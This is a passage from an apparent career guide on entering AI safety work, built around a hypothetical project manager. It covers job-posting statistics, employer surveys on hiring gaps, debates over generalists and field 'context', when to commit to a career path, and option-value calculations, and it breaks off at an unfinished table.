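For the move to managing research projects, the products of the first two columns add up to 1.67. The squares in each column add up to 1.82, so the distance is 1 − 1.67 ÷ 1.82, or about 0.08. That is well below the German average, and Ellen's six years would count as about five and a half. The distance to engineering is 0.68, so her six years would count as just under two.

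The distance of 0.08 is probably too low, because it is based on counting coordinating surgeons and coordinating researchers as the same task. If Ellen splits that row in two, so that hospital managers score 0.9 for coordinating clinical staff and 0 for coordinating researchers, and research managers the opposite, the distance rises to 0.53. Her six years would then count as less than three, although neither job has changed.

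The right figure lies between 0.08 and 0.53, because she would certainly use some of what she knows about handling surgeons with researchers. The German survey used broad task categories, so 0.08 is the figure to compare with its average. The 0.53 figure is more useful as a warning that broad labels can hide differences between tasks.

Ellen can narrow the range by asking a research team to let her sit in on two or three planning meetings. Before each meeting ends, she could write down which piece of work she expects to be late and why, then check with the team a month later. If she is right about as often as she would be at the hospital, coordinating researchers is mostly the same task. If she misses delays that everyone else at the meeting expected, she should give more weight to the higher end of the range.

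## Checking an aptitude against what AI safety employers ask for

If Ellen can predict which experiments will run late about as well as the researchers can, she could probably manage their projects. Whether anyone will hire her to do so depends on what employers want and who else applies. The evidence on this from job postings, employer surveys and applicants' accounts is somewhat mixed.

### What 3,654 job postings ask for

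The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security from 540 organisations between March 2023 and March 2026. Tags on each posting show which skills matter most in the job.

| Skill | Share of postings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 1,571 |
| Policy | 24% | 890 |
| Software engineering | 21% | 758 |
| Operations | 19% | 702 |
| Information security | 19% | 683 |
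| Management | 14% | 512 |
| Strategy | 12% (since June 2024) | 298 |
| Outreach | 7% | 253 |
| Data | 2% | 83 |
| Legal | 1% | 44 |
| Finance | 1% | 43 |

Many postings have two or three tags, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The operations tag also covered strategy jobs until mid-2024, and without them its share might be closer to 15%.

Research and policy were the most common pair of skills, appearing together in 11.3% of postings, followed by research and software engineering in 9.9%. But research is so common that it would often appear with other skills by chance. If the skill tags had been assigned at random, 383 postings would have had both research and policy, compared with the actual 414. Information security and software engineering appeared together much more often than expected by chance (231 postings against 142), as did operations and management (153 against 98). Research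 and management appeared together less often than expected (148 against 220). Ellen hopes to manage research projects, but about 70% of the management jobs on the board didn't have research as a main skill.

The skills employers ask for also depend on the type of employer. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 645 of the postings. They asked for information security in 48.7% of these, software engineering in 39.2%, research in 37.1%, and operations in only 42 postings. On the rest of the board, the share for information security was about 12%. 80,000 Hours lists only the jobs in which it thinks a person could do a lot of good, so these percentages don't represent the AI companies' hiring as a whole.

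Nonprofits mostly asked for research (47% of 440 postings), policy (30%) and outreach (21%). Few other employers asked for outreach. Public institutions asked for policy and research about equally often. More than half of their postings came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute asked for software engineering in a third of its postings, compared with 12% at other public bodies.

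The figures for leadership jobs look encouraging for someone like Ellen. Among 349 postings with words such as "Director", "Head" or "Chief" in the title, 52.4% were tagged with management, 35.5% with operations and 33.8% with policy. Only 8.6% were tagged with research, and 2.9% with software engineering. But the tags cover only the main skills, so the director of a research institute may still need a research background. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, suggests that many leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or used to be researchers, though it has no statistics on this.

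### Vacancies and scarcity

A count of vacancies doesn't measure how hard they are to fill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 research jobs attract 800 people who could do them well, while five jobs running training programmes attract four. A good researcher then has one chance in 20 of getting a job, while every good programme manager could get one. Someone who chose an aptitude by counting vacancies would still choose research. The count may also include the same job twice, since an employer who finds nobody suitable may advertise it again.

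The board also leaves out jobs that employers don't advertise. The blogger gergo (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, guessed that 30% to 50% of paid jobs never go through an open hiring round. An organisation may instead ask its contacts for names or start paying a volunteer. Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, agreed but estimated that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior ones.

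If organisations hired 100 senior and 100 junior people in a year, the board might therefore show 20 senior jobs and 80 junior ones. The leadership figures come from the few senior jobs that organisations advertised. Those may well be the jobs for which they had no researcher of their own to promote, in which case the figures would understate how important research is for leaders.

### Which people employers struggle to find

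Employers are a better source on scarcity. In 2025, Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run organisations working to make advanced AI go well. According to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results*, these organisations had trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew something about AI. A chief of staff takes work off a chief executive, for instance by running a hiring round or drafting public statements. The published summary has no counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 38 leaders wanted each kind of hire.

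Several of the leaders thought that a talented person, or one with one to three years of experience in a relevant skill, could get a job after a single course or fellowship on AI safety, except in technical research. One to three years of experience was also plenty for policy. Several recommended start-ups as a place to learn operations or engineering.

Senior jobs in management and operations were the hardest to fill in two surveys cited in *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, one by 80,000 Hours, which published the article, and one by a grantmaker. A top candidate might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100, which Ellen has never done. She may have a better chance in programme management, since one expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer people want the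 job.

Technical organisations are short of senior people too, which makes it harder for juniors to get in. John Teichman, who conducted 23 interviews for MATS in late 2025, traced the problem to supervision. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation with money for ten more juniors may have nobody to mentor them. It then hires only people who need little supervision.

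A bad hire would use up so much of that scarce time that these organisations rely above all on references from people they trust who have worked with the candidate. Ordinary academic references don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work without close supervision. A few larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get approval to hire them.

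Teichman's interviewees also said that technical candidates needed more research taste and more practice with large shared codebases. In governance, they said, many technically strong people didn't know which government agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Candidates could learn that from a book, but the interviewees thought people learn about political timing and relationships across parties only by working in government. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work.

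BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, heard much the same from a smaller group for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Hiring managers wanted people who could lead work independently from the start, and they accepted a strong record from outside the field.

This favours people who have already built an aptitude elsewhere, because another employer paid them while they still needed help. A beginner who hopes to learn the basics of management or engineering at an AI safety organisation may have to learn them somewhere else first, even if she has already settled on a path.

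### Are generalists the largest gap?

In AI safety hiring, a generalist is someone who does skilled work other than research, such as running programmes or operations. In April 2026, Kairos, which supports university groups, and the Constellation research centre announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists. The organisers argued that a lack of competent generalists was now holding the field back more than a lack of researchers. They claimed that organisations find generalists harder to hire than researchers, not that generalists do more good.

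As part of their evidence, they estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while seven programmes for other kinds of work would train about 300. Their list does name 20 research fellowships, but the total relies partly on private information and on projections from data that ended in late 2024. It also seems to count places rather than people. The organisers describe SPAR followed by MATS as a usual route for researchers, and anyone who did both in one year would count twice.

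The 300 places cover very different kinds of work. Two of the seven programmes are for founders and two are for policy staff, in the United States and the European Union. The others are for journalists, communicators and organisers of university groups. None is mainly for people who want to manage projects or run operations, so the training gap for someone like Ellen is wider than it looks from the totals.

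A small number of training places doesn't prove a shortage, since people can learn to manage almost anywhere. The organisers' account of applications is more relevant. They had heard that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified people, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications but often no more than five from people who are capable, committed to the mission and know enough about AI safety. They had spoken to about 30 senior leaders but didn't name the organisations or publish figures for each job. They were also recruiting for a programme whose appeal depended on the shortage.

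*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly reports, also from anecdotes, that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom are what the organisation is looking for. Hiring managers in a separate set of interviews gave more mixed accounts. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single special-projects job, while a hiring manager elsewhere routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage. Those candidates may not all have been good enough to hire, but 20 promising people is many more than the anecdotes suggest.

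Applicants' accounts don't suggest much of a shortage. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) described six months of trying to move into the field from freelance web design. As a volunteer, she redesigned one AI safety organisation's events page and another's whole website. She also took a short course, sought career advice and went to a conference in London, where people told her again that the field needed her skills. By June she had some promising leads but no paid contract. Several people replied with similar stories, including one who had been looking for an operations job for more than six months.

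These accounts can't show how common the experience is, because people who found a job quickly have less reason to write about it. Marais also uses "generalist" for anyone whose specialism isn't research or policy, whereas the residency's organisers meant programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. An organisation can badly need a chief of staff without needing a web designer, and people who hear that the field needs generalists can't be expected to know which roles are meant.

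One commenter, who works in communications, thought people should at least say the field is short of "highly skilled generalists", not just "generalists". The commenter argued that if demand were really so high, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, asked how he could put that in an advertisement. He said the word "senior" puts off talented young people, and "highly skilled" mostly tests whether applicants are confident. Asking for people who have already done the job excludes those who could do it but haven't. Referrals from trusted colleagues work well, but if he relies on them, he never hires anyone from outside his circle.

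The dispute had taken a sharper form in February, when Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked how work could be neglected if every job attracted hundreds of excellent applicants. Barnes replied that many applicants with great credentials still lack the particular skills or field knowledge the job requires, and that organisations can't easily manage more people. Nick answered that only employers with plenty of good applicants can be so choosy, and that technology companies in a hurry during the pandemic had hired people who weren't a perfect fit and trained them. Nick also asked why funders don't spend more on managers and training if management is the bottleneck.

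An employer's size probably partly explains how cautious it is about hiring, since a company with 50,000 staff can absorb a bad hire far more easily than a charity with 12. But leaving a post empty also holds an organisation back, especially one that thinks it has only a few years to make a difference.

Employers can face a severe shortage of qualified people while applicants face heavy competition if a job requires several qualities at once. Suppose 300 people apply for a job. Of these, 20% have a strong record of running projects, 20% reason well about strategy, and 10% know the field well. If these qualities are unrelated, only about one applicant has all three (300 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2). If the job didn't require knowing the field, about 12 would qualify. These figures are invented, but they show why a person who already has the other two qualities could gain so much from learning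 about AI safety.

The residency could help only a few people. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes its first cohort, whose projects included workshops for experienced professionals and a talent directory for several organisations to share. In May, BlueDot held an online panel called "AI Safety Needs Generalists". Some people the residency had just turned down attended and got rather frustrated in the chat, according to *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026).

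Organisations probably struggle to find experienced managers and operators who understand the field. There is much less evidence of unmet demand for people who are merely willing and capable, so hearing that AI safety needs generalists isn't enough reason for Ellen to resign from the hospital.

### Context and why employers want it

Employers use the word "context" for knowledge of AI safety's problems, organisations and arguments. gergo describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round and couldn't understand why. After going to an effective altruism conference, this person told gergo that they now understood.

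According to gergo, context includes knowing what the organisations do and how they expect their work to reduce the risk. It also includes familiarity with ideas such as recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), the field's main books, its leading figures and critics, and its history with effective altruism.

80,000 Hours gives several reasons why employers care. A senior manager often has to stand in for the organisation's leaders, and AI safety organisations don't set priorities as an ordinary charity or start-up would. Ellen might save a hospital money by signing a ten-year office lease, but the same lease could be a serious mistake at an organisation whose leaders expect AI to transform the world within three years. People who believe in the mission also tend to work better and be happier, and overworked staff are reluctant to spend months explaining the field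 to a newcomer.

How much context a job requires depends on how many such judgements it involves. gergo thinks context matters most in strategy research, fundraising within the field, upper management and fieldbuilding, which means bringing people into AI safety and helping them find useful work. He expects it to matter less in information security, communications, operations and experimental research, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that almost every operations job in a small organisation requires some familiarity with the field. Accountants and lawyers usually need no context, while someone who decides which fellows to admit needs a lot.

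Some employers also want applicants to agree that the risk from AI is serious. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group, told gergo that he cared whether applicants took the risk seriously and had thought about how soon it might arrive, not whether they knew the field's jargon or its famous names. An applicant can know every argument and still find them unconvincing. Pretending to be convinced would be a mistake, because she would soon be arguing with her colleagues about what the organisation is for.

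People disagree about how long it takes to learn the necessary context. One manager at a think tank that covers dozens of subjects thought a really good programme manager could learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks. One of the residency's organisers replied that in his experience it can take months and often doesn't work, because newcomers tend to start with bad ideas about what matters. Another organisation hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions, and that person learned enough in weeks. The two views may be about different jobs, since running a conference well takes much less context than deciding whether the field needs it.

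BlueDot recommends its own free 30-hour course as a first step. It has an interest in calling context the biggest barrier, but the 38 leaders mentioned its courses more than any other programme.

All this weakens the case for spending many years on an aptitude before getting involved in the field. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on questions of strategy. Many organisations train and promote their own junior staff because they can't find experienced people who think as they do. gergo expects some managers to prefer a less experienced insider because they think older people are harder to persuade. This assumption is unfair to many older applicants, but they may still face it.

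So a person who takes the aptitude-first approach would do well to start learning the context early, while her main job is still elsewhere. A few hours a week for a year comes to well over 100 hours, several times the length of BlueDot's course. She would also find out whether she agrees with the people she hopes to work for.

### Ten postings

In an evening or two, Ellen can find out how her aptitude compares with what employers want. She should collect ten postings, including some that have closed, for jobs she would be glad to take at five or more employers. Then she lists the main requirements and counts how many postings include each. For every requirement, she writes down what she could show an employer today and where she could learn whatever is missing.

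80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, for example, describes a chief of staff who would act as a "thought partner" to the director of operations and do much of the work of running the team. Ellen could cite her six years of getting departments to finish shared projects as evidence that she could help run the team. To be a useful thought partner, she would also need to understand what 80,000 Hours is trying to achieve and why. An expression of interest may not lead to a job soon, so she should treat it as evidence of what the employer wants rather than as a vacancy.

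Her results might look like this, with invented counts.

| Requirement | Postings out of 10 | What Ellen can show | Where she could learn the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running projects across several teams | 8 | Six years of hospital projects | She has it |
| Explaining decisions in writing | 6 | Briefs for the hospital's board | She has it |
| Managing staff directly | 6 | Two trainees | At the hospital |
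| Working with researchers | 5 | Nothing yet | Partly at the hospital, with its medical researchers |
| Understanding how the employer hopes to reduce AI risk | 9 | Some reading | Inside the field |
| Helping an organisation grow fast | 3 | Nothing | At a start-up |

Her aptitude is in demand, since eight of the ten postings list it. If only one or two did, she would need to describe it more broadly or reconsider what kind of job to look for. She most often falls short on context, which she can't learn at the hospital. Growing an organisation matters in only three postings, so she has little reason to move to a start-up for that experience alone. She can ask for more staff to manage where she is.

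She should treat a requirement differently if skill can't make up for not meeting it. Some government jobs are open only to citizens, or to people with a law degree or a security clearance. If most of her ten postings have the same requirement of this kind, the career has a fixed entry route, and she needs to plan for it from the start.

She will learn little about senior jobs from postings, because employers never advertise most of them. She could instead ask two or three people who recently started a senior job how they got it and what they still had to learn when they arrived.

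She also has to make "context" specific enough to learn. "Understand AI safety" is too broad, but she could spend a month learning to explain why a particular organisation tests models for dangerous abilities, and what it would stop doing if its budget fell by a third. She could then write a two-page answer and ask someone there to criticise it. Advisers often tell newcomers to write in public, and several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that this makes it easier to advance a candidate. West is more sceptical and would rather see clear evidence of success at the work itself, which for most jobs isn't writing.

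A small contract would give Ellen that evidence. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that employers make too little use of part-time and consulting work. Such work lets both sides test the fit without much commitment, though it can be hard to find. Ellen might offer to run one workshop or one hiring round for a fixed fee. If nobody will pay her, she could volunteer for one short project, but she should agree on an end date and a reference beforehand. A researcher who had watched her rescue a late project could tell another employer far more than the hospital's chief executive could.

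## Deciding when to aim at one path from the start

Ellen can fill most of the gaps in her table without leaving the hospital, but some experience is hard to get outside the field. That was one reason 80,000 Hours changed its main advice about career capital. Its 2017 career guide told readers to concentrate on transferable career capital, which would help them almost anywhere, and recommended consulting as a way to get it. 80,000 Hours came to think this could lead people to neglect experience, such as working at an AI company or studying synthetic biology, that would help them enter the most useful jobs. Its *What you should know about our updated career guide* explains the advice that replaced this in 2023.

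### The trouble with consulting

80,000 Hours explained its doubts about consulting in a separate article. Consultants it knew had spent their time learning about the computer systems of Japanese banks, or about sewage companies. They rarely managed anyone in their first few years, whereas junior staff at a charity often manage volunteers or freelancers much sooner. Consultants also learned how to improve large organisations, while most of the organisations that 80,000 Hours recommended had fewer than 50 staff and needed someone to set up basic systems. Compared with a job at a good nonprofit working on a pressing problem, 80,000 Hours found that consulting was clearly better only for savings.

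Students who got an offer from a consulting firm tended to stop looking. The firms make offers around September, months before most graduate schools and other employers decide, so a student may accept one before she knows her other options. 80,000 Hours guessed that someone with an offer from a top firm had at least a 65% chance of finding something better if she looked more widely. It had even met people with relevant doctorates from top programmes who thought they still needed to spend time in consulting.

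Over seven years, 80,000 Hours watched a number of people take prestigious corporate jobs and then return to work on the problems they cared about. Most didn't seem to have more useful skills or better positions than people who had worked on those problems throughout, but they weren't obviously worse off either. This is an adviser's impression of people who chose their own careers, and it leaves out anyone who went into consulting and never came back. It gives a young person little reason to take a detour through consulting, but it doesn't show that the detour does much harm.

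### Concrete backup plans

In 2023, 80,000 Hours advised people to "get good at something useful". This meant choosing a valuable skill that suited them, finding somewhere to practise it, and working out specific alternatives in case the plan failed, rather than relying on a general hope that their skills would transfer.

A computer science student who wants to test new AI models for dangerous abilities could spend two years learning how, then apply to three companies that test ordinary software if she has no offer by the end. She can check this plan now by asking the companies whether they would interview someone with that experience. If two of them would, she can reasonably specialise, because she doesn't need skills that every employer wants. If she took a general management job to keep her options open, she wouldn't find out which options it had kept open until she tried to leave.

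The new advice still started with a skill rather than a path, and it still counted transferability in a skill's favour, other things being equal. 80,000 Hours suggested that readers have a long-term vision, which need only be a vague idea of where they would like to end up. They would then work backwards from that vision to possible next steps, and forwards from the opportunities they already had.

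The case against consulting is also a weak objection to Karnofsky's advice. He wants people to practise the skill they mean to use, whereas the 2017 guide recommended a job largely for the options it would create later. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both lead people to work outside the field. *Every forum post on EA career choice and job search* (2025) reports that its compiler needed over a year to understand the disagreements about building a career, including whether to focus on aptitudes or on a cause.

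### Starting from what the problem needs

One reader of Karnofsky's post raised a better objection to his approach. They thought the post had probably been bad for their own plans because it let them carry on much as before. They suggested that anyone who takes career advice seriously should be suspicious if it recommends roughly what they were already going to do.

An aptitude-first plan is especially open to this complaint because nearly any decent job exercises some aptitude. Ellen could stay at the hospital for another ten years and get better every year at managing projects without coming closer to working on AI. If she started from the problem, she would have to say who is failing to do what, and which of her skills would help. She might conclude that research teams lack managers who can follow an argument about experiments, which would give her something to do this month that she wouldn't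 otherwise have done.

Working in the field also corrects mistakes about which skills matter. If Ellen has spent a year learning to program but the research team needs someone to hire its staff, she will probably find out within weeks of joining, whereas she might never find out at the hospital. She would also do some useful work while she learned, among colleagues who shared her reasons for doing it. For someone who can get a job that teaches them a lot, this is probably the strongest case for choosing a path first.

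The reader's story is weaker evidence than the argument. They hadn't reread the post before commenting, and they had begun to suspect themselves of the opposite mistake, investing too little in long-term career capital. Someone who starts from the problem can also misjudge what it needs, particularly if they have never worked on it.

### Is cautious advice only for the crowd?

The same reader thought that building aptitudes was reasonable advice for a large audience but not for exceptional people. If the audience were all geniuses, the reader would recommend long shots such as founding a start-up, where most people fail and a few achieve a great deal. If a whole community took that advice, most of its members would fail and might not be much use in an emergency.

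A group can usually take long shots more safely than one person can. Suppose 100 people can each choose between a safe job that does 4 units of good and a gamble with a 5% chance of doing 100 units and a 95% chance of doing none. If they all gamble, each person will probably achieve nothing, but together they can expect about 500 units instead of 400, and the chance that they all fail is below 1%.

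The reader's conclusion makes more sense if exceptional people have better odds. If an ordinary person has only a 1% chance of success, her gamble is worth 1 unit on average, and she should take the safe job, which is worth 4. Someone with a 20% chance should gamble even if she would be twice as good as other people at the safe job, because 20 units is far more than 8. The number of other people trying also matters. If there is room for only five successes, a second hundred gamblers will add very little, and the world will lose the 400 units they could have produced in safe jobs.

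A person needs to estimate her own odds and the number of competitors, which is easier than deciding whether she is exceptional. Many people who think they are exceptional will be wrong, and some exceptional people won't realise they are. The tests she has already done should help her estimate. If experienced researchers keep telling her that her work is among the best they have seen from a beginner, she has better reason to try a long shot than someone who has only read that talented people should take risks.

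Start-ups are an odd example, since founding organisations is one of Karnofsky's nine aptitudes. He thinks that anyone extremely excited about an idea that could succeed may learn a lot by trying it, even if the company has nothing to do with the long-run future. Choosing a path can also carry little risk, as when a student decides at 18 to join the civil service.

The reader may also have been too gloomy about people whose bets fail. How far a failed bet sets someone back depends on what they can do next. After three years, the founder of a failed company has hired people, managed money and persuaded strangers to pay for something, but a philosopher who has spent three years preparing for one research post may have much less to show another employer.

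### Ngo's defence of outside experience

Richard Ngo, who was working in AI safety, argued in *The career and the community* (2019) that most people in effective altruism should spend at least their first few working years building career capital, usually outside the movement's own organisations. He thought the movement overrated graduates who went straight into its causes, and worried that talk of a "skill gap" would make people forget about reputation and connections. Much of his excitement about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, came from its team's networks, credentials and familiarity with American politics.

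Ngo thought almost all the best mentors worked elsewhere. A future head of operations might learn most at a start-up run by a successful serial entrepreneur, and a future researcher might learn most from a professor who was good at supervising, whatever the topic. People could also take more risks in a job whose success wasn't their main goal. New graduates use up a lot of their supervisors' time. Ngo's guess, which he called very uninformed, was that they take six months to two years to become a net benefit to their employer. He thought the same person might often be more than ten times as valuable after some years working elsewhere, though he was very unsure of this too.

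His best example is the World Bank. A senior executive there can influence the priorities of whole governments, but it would be hard to advise a student to stake her career on becoming one. After a couple of years at the bank, she would have a much better idea of her chances. She could stay if she was rising fast. Otherwise, she could try another field or apply for jobs that address her chosen problem directly, with more to offer than she had as a student.

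Ngo marked the claims his argument depended on most. One was that important skills are fairly transferable. He expected experience leading one team to help with leading most others, and thought a doctorate did more to teach people how to do research than to make them experts on a topic. The studies of transfer and pay partly support this where the tasks are similar. Another of his claims was that people do far less good in the first few years of their careers than later on, which is much harder to rely on for anyone with short timelines.

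The AI safety job market has since supported part of Ngo's case. John Teichman's interviewees in 2025 described organisations that had money for more junior researchers but nobody free to supervise them. Those organisations would surely have welcomed people whom another employer had already trained. But many employers in the field also want context, which is hard to acquire entirely from outside. Ngo also allowed for exceptions. He thought some people should go straight into the field if they were clearly an excellent fit and learned very fast, and he took seriously the danger that others would lose their motivation or values among colleagues who didn't share them.

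### When the recommendations change

Another drawback of following recommended paths is that the recommendations can change faster than a person can change careers. According to Ngo, people in effective altruism first heard that the movement was mainly short of money, and many took well-paid jobs to donate. Then they heard it was short of talent. Talented graduates applied to its organisations, couldn't get jobs because they had few practical skills, and became disillusioned. Next, 80,000 Hours explained that the movement actually lacked people with specific skills. Meanwhile, the people who had taken jobs to donate found that their choice had gone out of fashion. Politics was a recommended path by 2019 but hadn't been a few years earlier, and Ngo wondered what else the movement was overlooking.

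These changes didn't hurt everyone equally. A banker who had planned to donate still had a salary to donate from. Someone who had followed the 2017 advice and become a consultant would at least have had money to live on while she retrained. But a graduate who had turned down other work to wait for a job in the movement might have had neither savings nor experience.

Advice to build general career capital changed as well, so avoiding narrow paths wouldn't have fully protected people from such changes. But someone with her own reasons for a choice is less exposed than someone following a list. Ellen could ask whether she would still want a career in AI policy if 80,000 Hours stopped recommending it. If she would, because she has read the draft laws, knows two people who work on them and thinks they need someone like her, a new list alone shouldn't change her mind.

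Lists can also draw people away from work they would do better. Todd worried about this in a conversation with his colleague Arden Koehler, *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (2020). 80,000 Hours had tended to nudge people towards economics because a doctorate in it is useful for policy and several kinds of research. Todd thought someone who would only just succeed as an economist but could be an outstanding psychologist would do more good in psychology, even though it is less useful on average.

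### What favours an early commitment

People lose more by waiting to choose a path when its entry route is long and fixed. Someone who wants to be a professor needs a doctorate and publications, so each year spent exploring other options delays every later stage. Waiting also sets people back if they can learn the essential knowledge only by doing the job.

Committing early to one path is safer when demand for the work is steady, since there will probably still be jobs when the training ends. It is also safer when other fields pay well for the same skills, because the training won't be wasted if the person never gets the job she wanted. The worst case is a career with a long entry route, few vacancies and skills that no other employers want. Someone who chooses it has to commit before she knows whether she is good at the work, and may end up with no job and no other use for her training.

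Here is a rough judgement of four careers that matter to AI safety.

| Career | Long, fixed entry route | Knowledge learned only on the inside | Steady demand | Good pay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | No | Some | Strong in recent years | Yes |
| Government | In some posts | A great deal | Fairly steady, apart from political changes | Sometimes |
| Academia | Yes | Some | Weak for permanent posts | Depends on the subject |
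| Engineering inside AI companies | No | A great deal | Strong in recent years, hard to predict | Yes |

**Information security** is the easiest of the four to commit to. Karnofsky's 2021 post quotes a forecast by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser that there would probably be dozens of security roles focused on global catastrophic risks within ten years. They added that people who learned the skills but never got such a role could still have a very well-paid career. Judging by the 80,000 Hours job board, the demand now exists, although many of the postings may be for ordinary security work at AI companies.

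A student can therefore choose the occupation now and the employer later. She would learn most of the skill at any large technology company that is a serious target for attackers. She probably can't learn there how researchers at an AI company handle its models from day to day, or which safeguards they would be tempted to get around. It would make sense to move to an AI company once she is good enough to be trusted with that problem, rather than waiting to become a senior manager elsewhere.

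In **government**, choosing an institution early makes more sense than choosing a specific job early. Officials learn whom to persuade, and when, mostly by working there, but they can move between problems without starting again. An official who moves from five years of drug regulation to a team writing rules for AI already knows how her department makes decisions, even if she knows little about AI.

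Ellen could use this route. A health department might hire her for her hospital experience, and she could apply for AI work from inside the government when a post opened. She should first find out whether the jobs she eventually wants require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. If they require a degree, Karnofsky would have her consider a junior job before paying for the degree. An election could close the team she hoped to join, so she should be able to imagine being happy in the department for a long time even if she never joins that team.

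**Academia** has the most rigid entry route of the four and the fewest permanent jobs at the end, so the choice of subject matters a lot. 80,000 Hours rated economics and machine learning highly for graduate study partly because people who don't become professors have very good alternatives. A machine learning student with impressive early results can sometimes get a research job at an AI company before finishing the doctorate. A philosophy student can also do valuable work on AI, but fewer employers will compete to hire her if she leaves halfway through.

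She doesn't have to choose an AI safety topic straight away. Karnofsky encourages young academics to succeed by their field's usual standards first, and Ngo's view of doctorates supports the same approach. The exception might be a student whose only good supervisor already works on AI safety. If she would be an average economist but an excellent psychologist, the better job market in economics may not be enough reason to choose it.

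For **engineering inside AI companies**, joining a company early matters more than committing to the path early. Nearly any software job teaches the basics, so an eighteen-year-old who likes programming loses little by putting off the decision. But few other employers can let an engineer work on the largest models or see how a company decides that one is ready to release. 80,000 Hours thought its old advice had led people to neglect this kind of experience. An engineer who has decided to work on safety should probably apply as soon as she has a realistic chance of being hired, rather than stay at an unrelated software company to get promoted.

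Entry is competitive even though the route is short. In 2021 Karnofsky guessed that someone who started at a coding school would have to be in the top few per cent of its students to get a job at a company such as DeepMind or OpenAI. Those who fail to get in can still earn a good living from software as long as demand for programmers holds up, which past vacancies do not reliably predict.

Someone who gets the job they aimed for may still not end up working on safety. An engineer who wants to do safety work may join an AI company on a team that makes its models more capable, and find after two years that the salary is hard to give up. Before accepting, she should ask which of the company's safety teams have taken engineers from other teams in the past year, and talk to one of those engineers.

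## Putting a number on keeping options open

An engineer who commits to one AI company can be wrong about both the company and which safety work matters. Ellen would face a similar risk in the health department. She could train now for one kind of AI policy, such as writing rules on how companies test new models. Or she could stay in general project work until it is clearer which policies matter, and do less good in the meantime. People in her position often hear that they should keep their options open, but not how much good they should give up to do so.

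Option value is the extra value a choice has because it lets a person act on what they learn later. Economists worked out how to calculate it for wild land and factories, and the same method works for careers.

### A valley and a factory

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that a government can develop but never restore. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest version of their model. In it, an official can develop a valley this year, or preserve it and decide again next year, when she will know more.

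Here are some invented numbers. From next year on, a developed valley will be worth 6. A preserved valley will be worth 10 if it turns out to shelter a valuable species and 0 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. An official who settles the valley's future today compares 6 with an average of 5, and plans to develop. If she waits for the biologists' report, she can preserve the valley when it is worth 10 and develop it for 6 when it isn't, which averages 8. The option value is the extra 2. In general,

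option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

where A and B are the future values of the preserved and the developed valley, max picks the larger, and E takes the average over everything that might happen. The option value can't be negative, because an official who has read the report can always do what she would have done without it. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Someone who cares only about the average result should still pay for the chance to decide later.

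Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to companies. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10%. The expected revenue is worth $1,100 today ($100 now, plus $100 a year from then on), so building the factory now has an expected profit of $100. If the firm waits a year, it will build only if the price rises, for a profit of $650. Since the price has a 50% chance of rising, the expected profit from waiting is about $295 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

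Waiting pays here because the firm is uncertain about the price, will learn it soon, and can't get its money back if it builds the factory and the price falls. The firm should build at once if the price were sure to stay at $100, or if it wouldn't learn the new price for twenty years, because a profit of $650 that far off would be worth very little in today's money. And if it could resell the factory for what it paid, it could build now and sell if the price fell.

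Fisher argued that the valley and the factory involve the same option value, but Traeger (2013) disagreed in *What's the Option?*. Arrow and Fisher's figure is what the news is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's figure, about $195 in the example, is what waiting adds to the best the firm could do if it had to build now or never.

Suppose developing the valley this year is worth 5 more than preserving it. The biologists' report would still be worth 2 to an official who waited, but she would lose 3 overall by waiting. Similarly, an adviser may be right that Ellen would learn something useful by keeping her options open for another year, but wrong to conclude that she should.

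### A specialist and a generalist

The same reasoning applies when comparing two people starting out in AI safety. The specialist trains for one intervention, such as export controls on AI chips. The generalist has useful skills but hasn't committed to any intervention. Employers in the field use "generalist" more narrowly. All the numbers in this comparison are invented.

The specialist does 10 units of good a year if her intervention turns out to matter, and 2 if it doesn't. The generalist does 6. After one year, both learn which intervention matters. The generalist can retrain for it in half a year, but a specialist who chose wrongly needs two years, because she has more to learn and has to find a new employer. Neither does any good while retraining, and each does 10 units a year afterwards.

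Over ten years, the totals are:

| | First year | Retraining | Remaining years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
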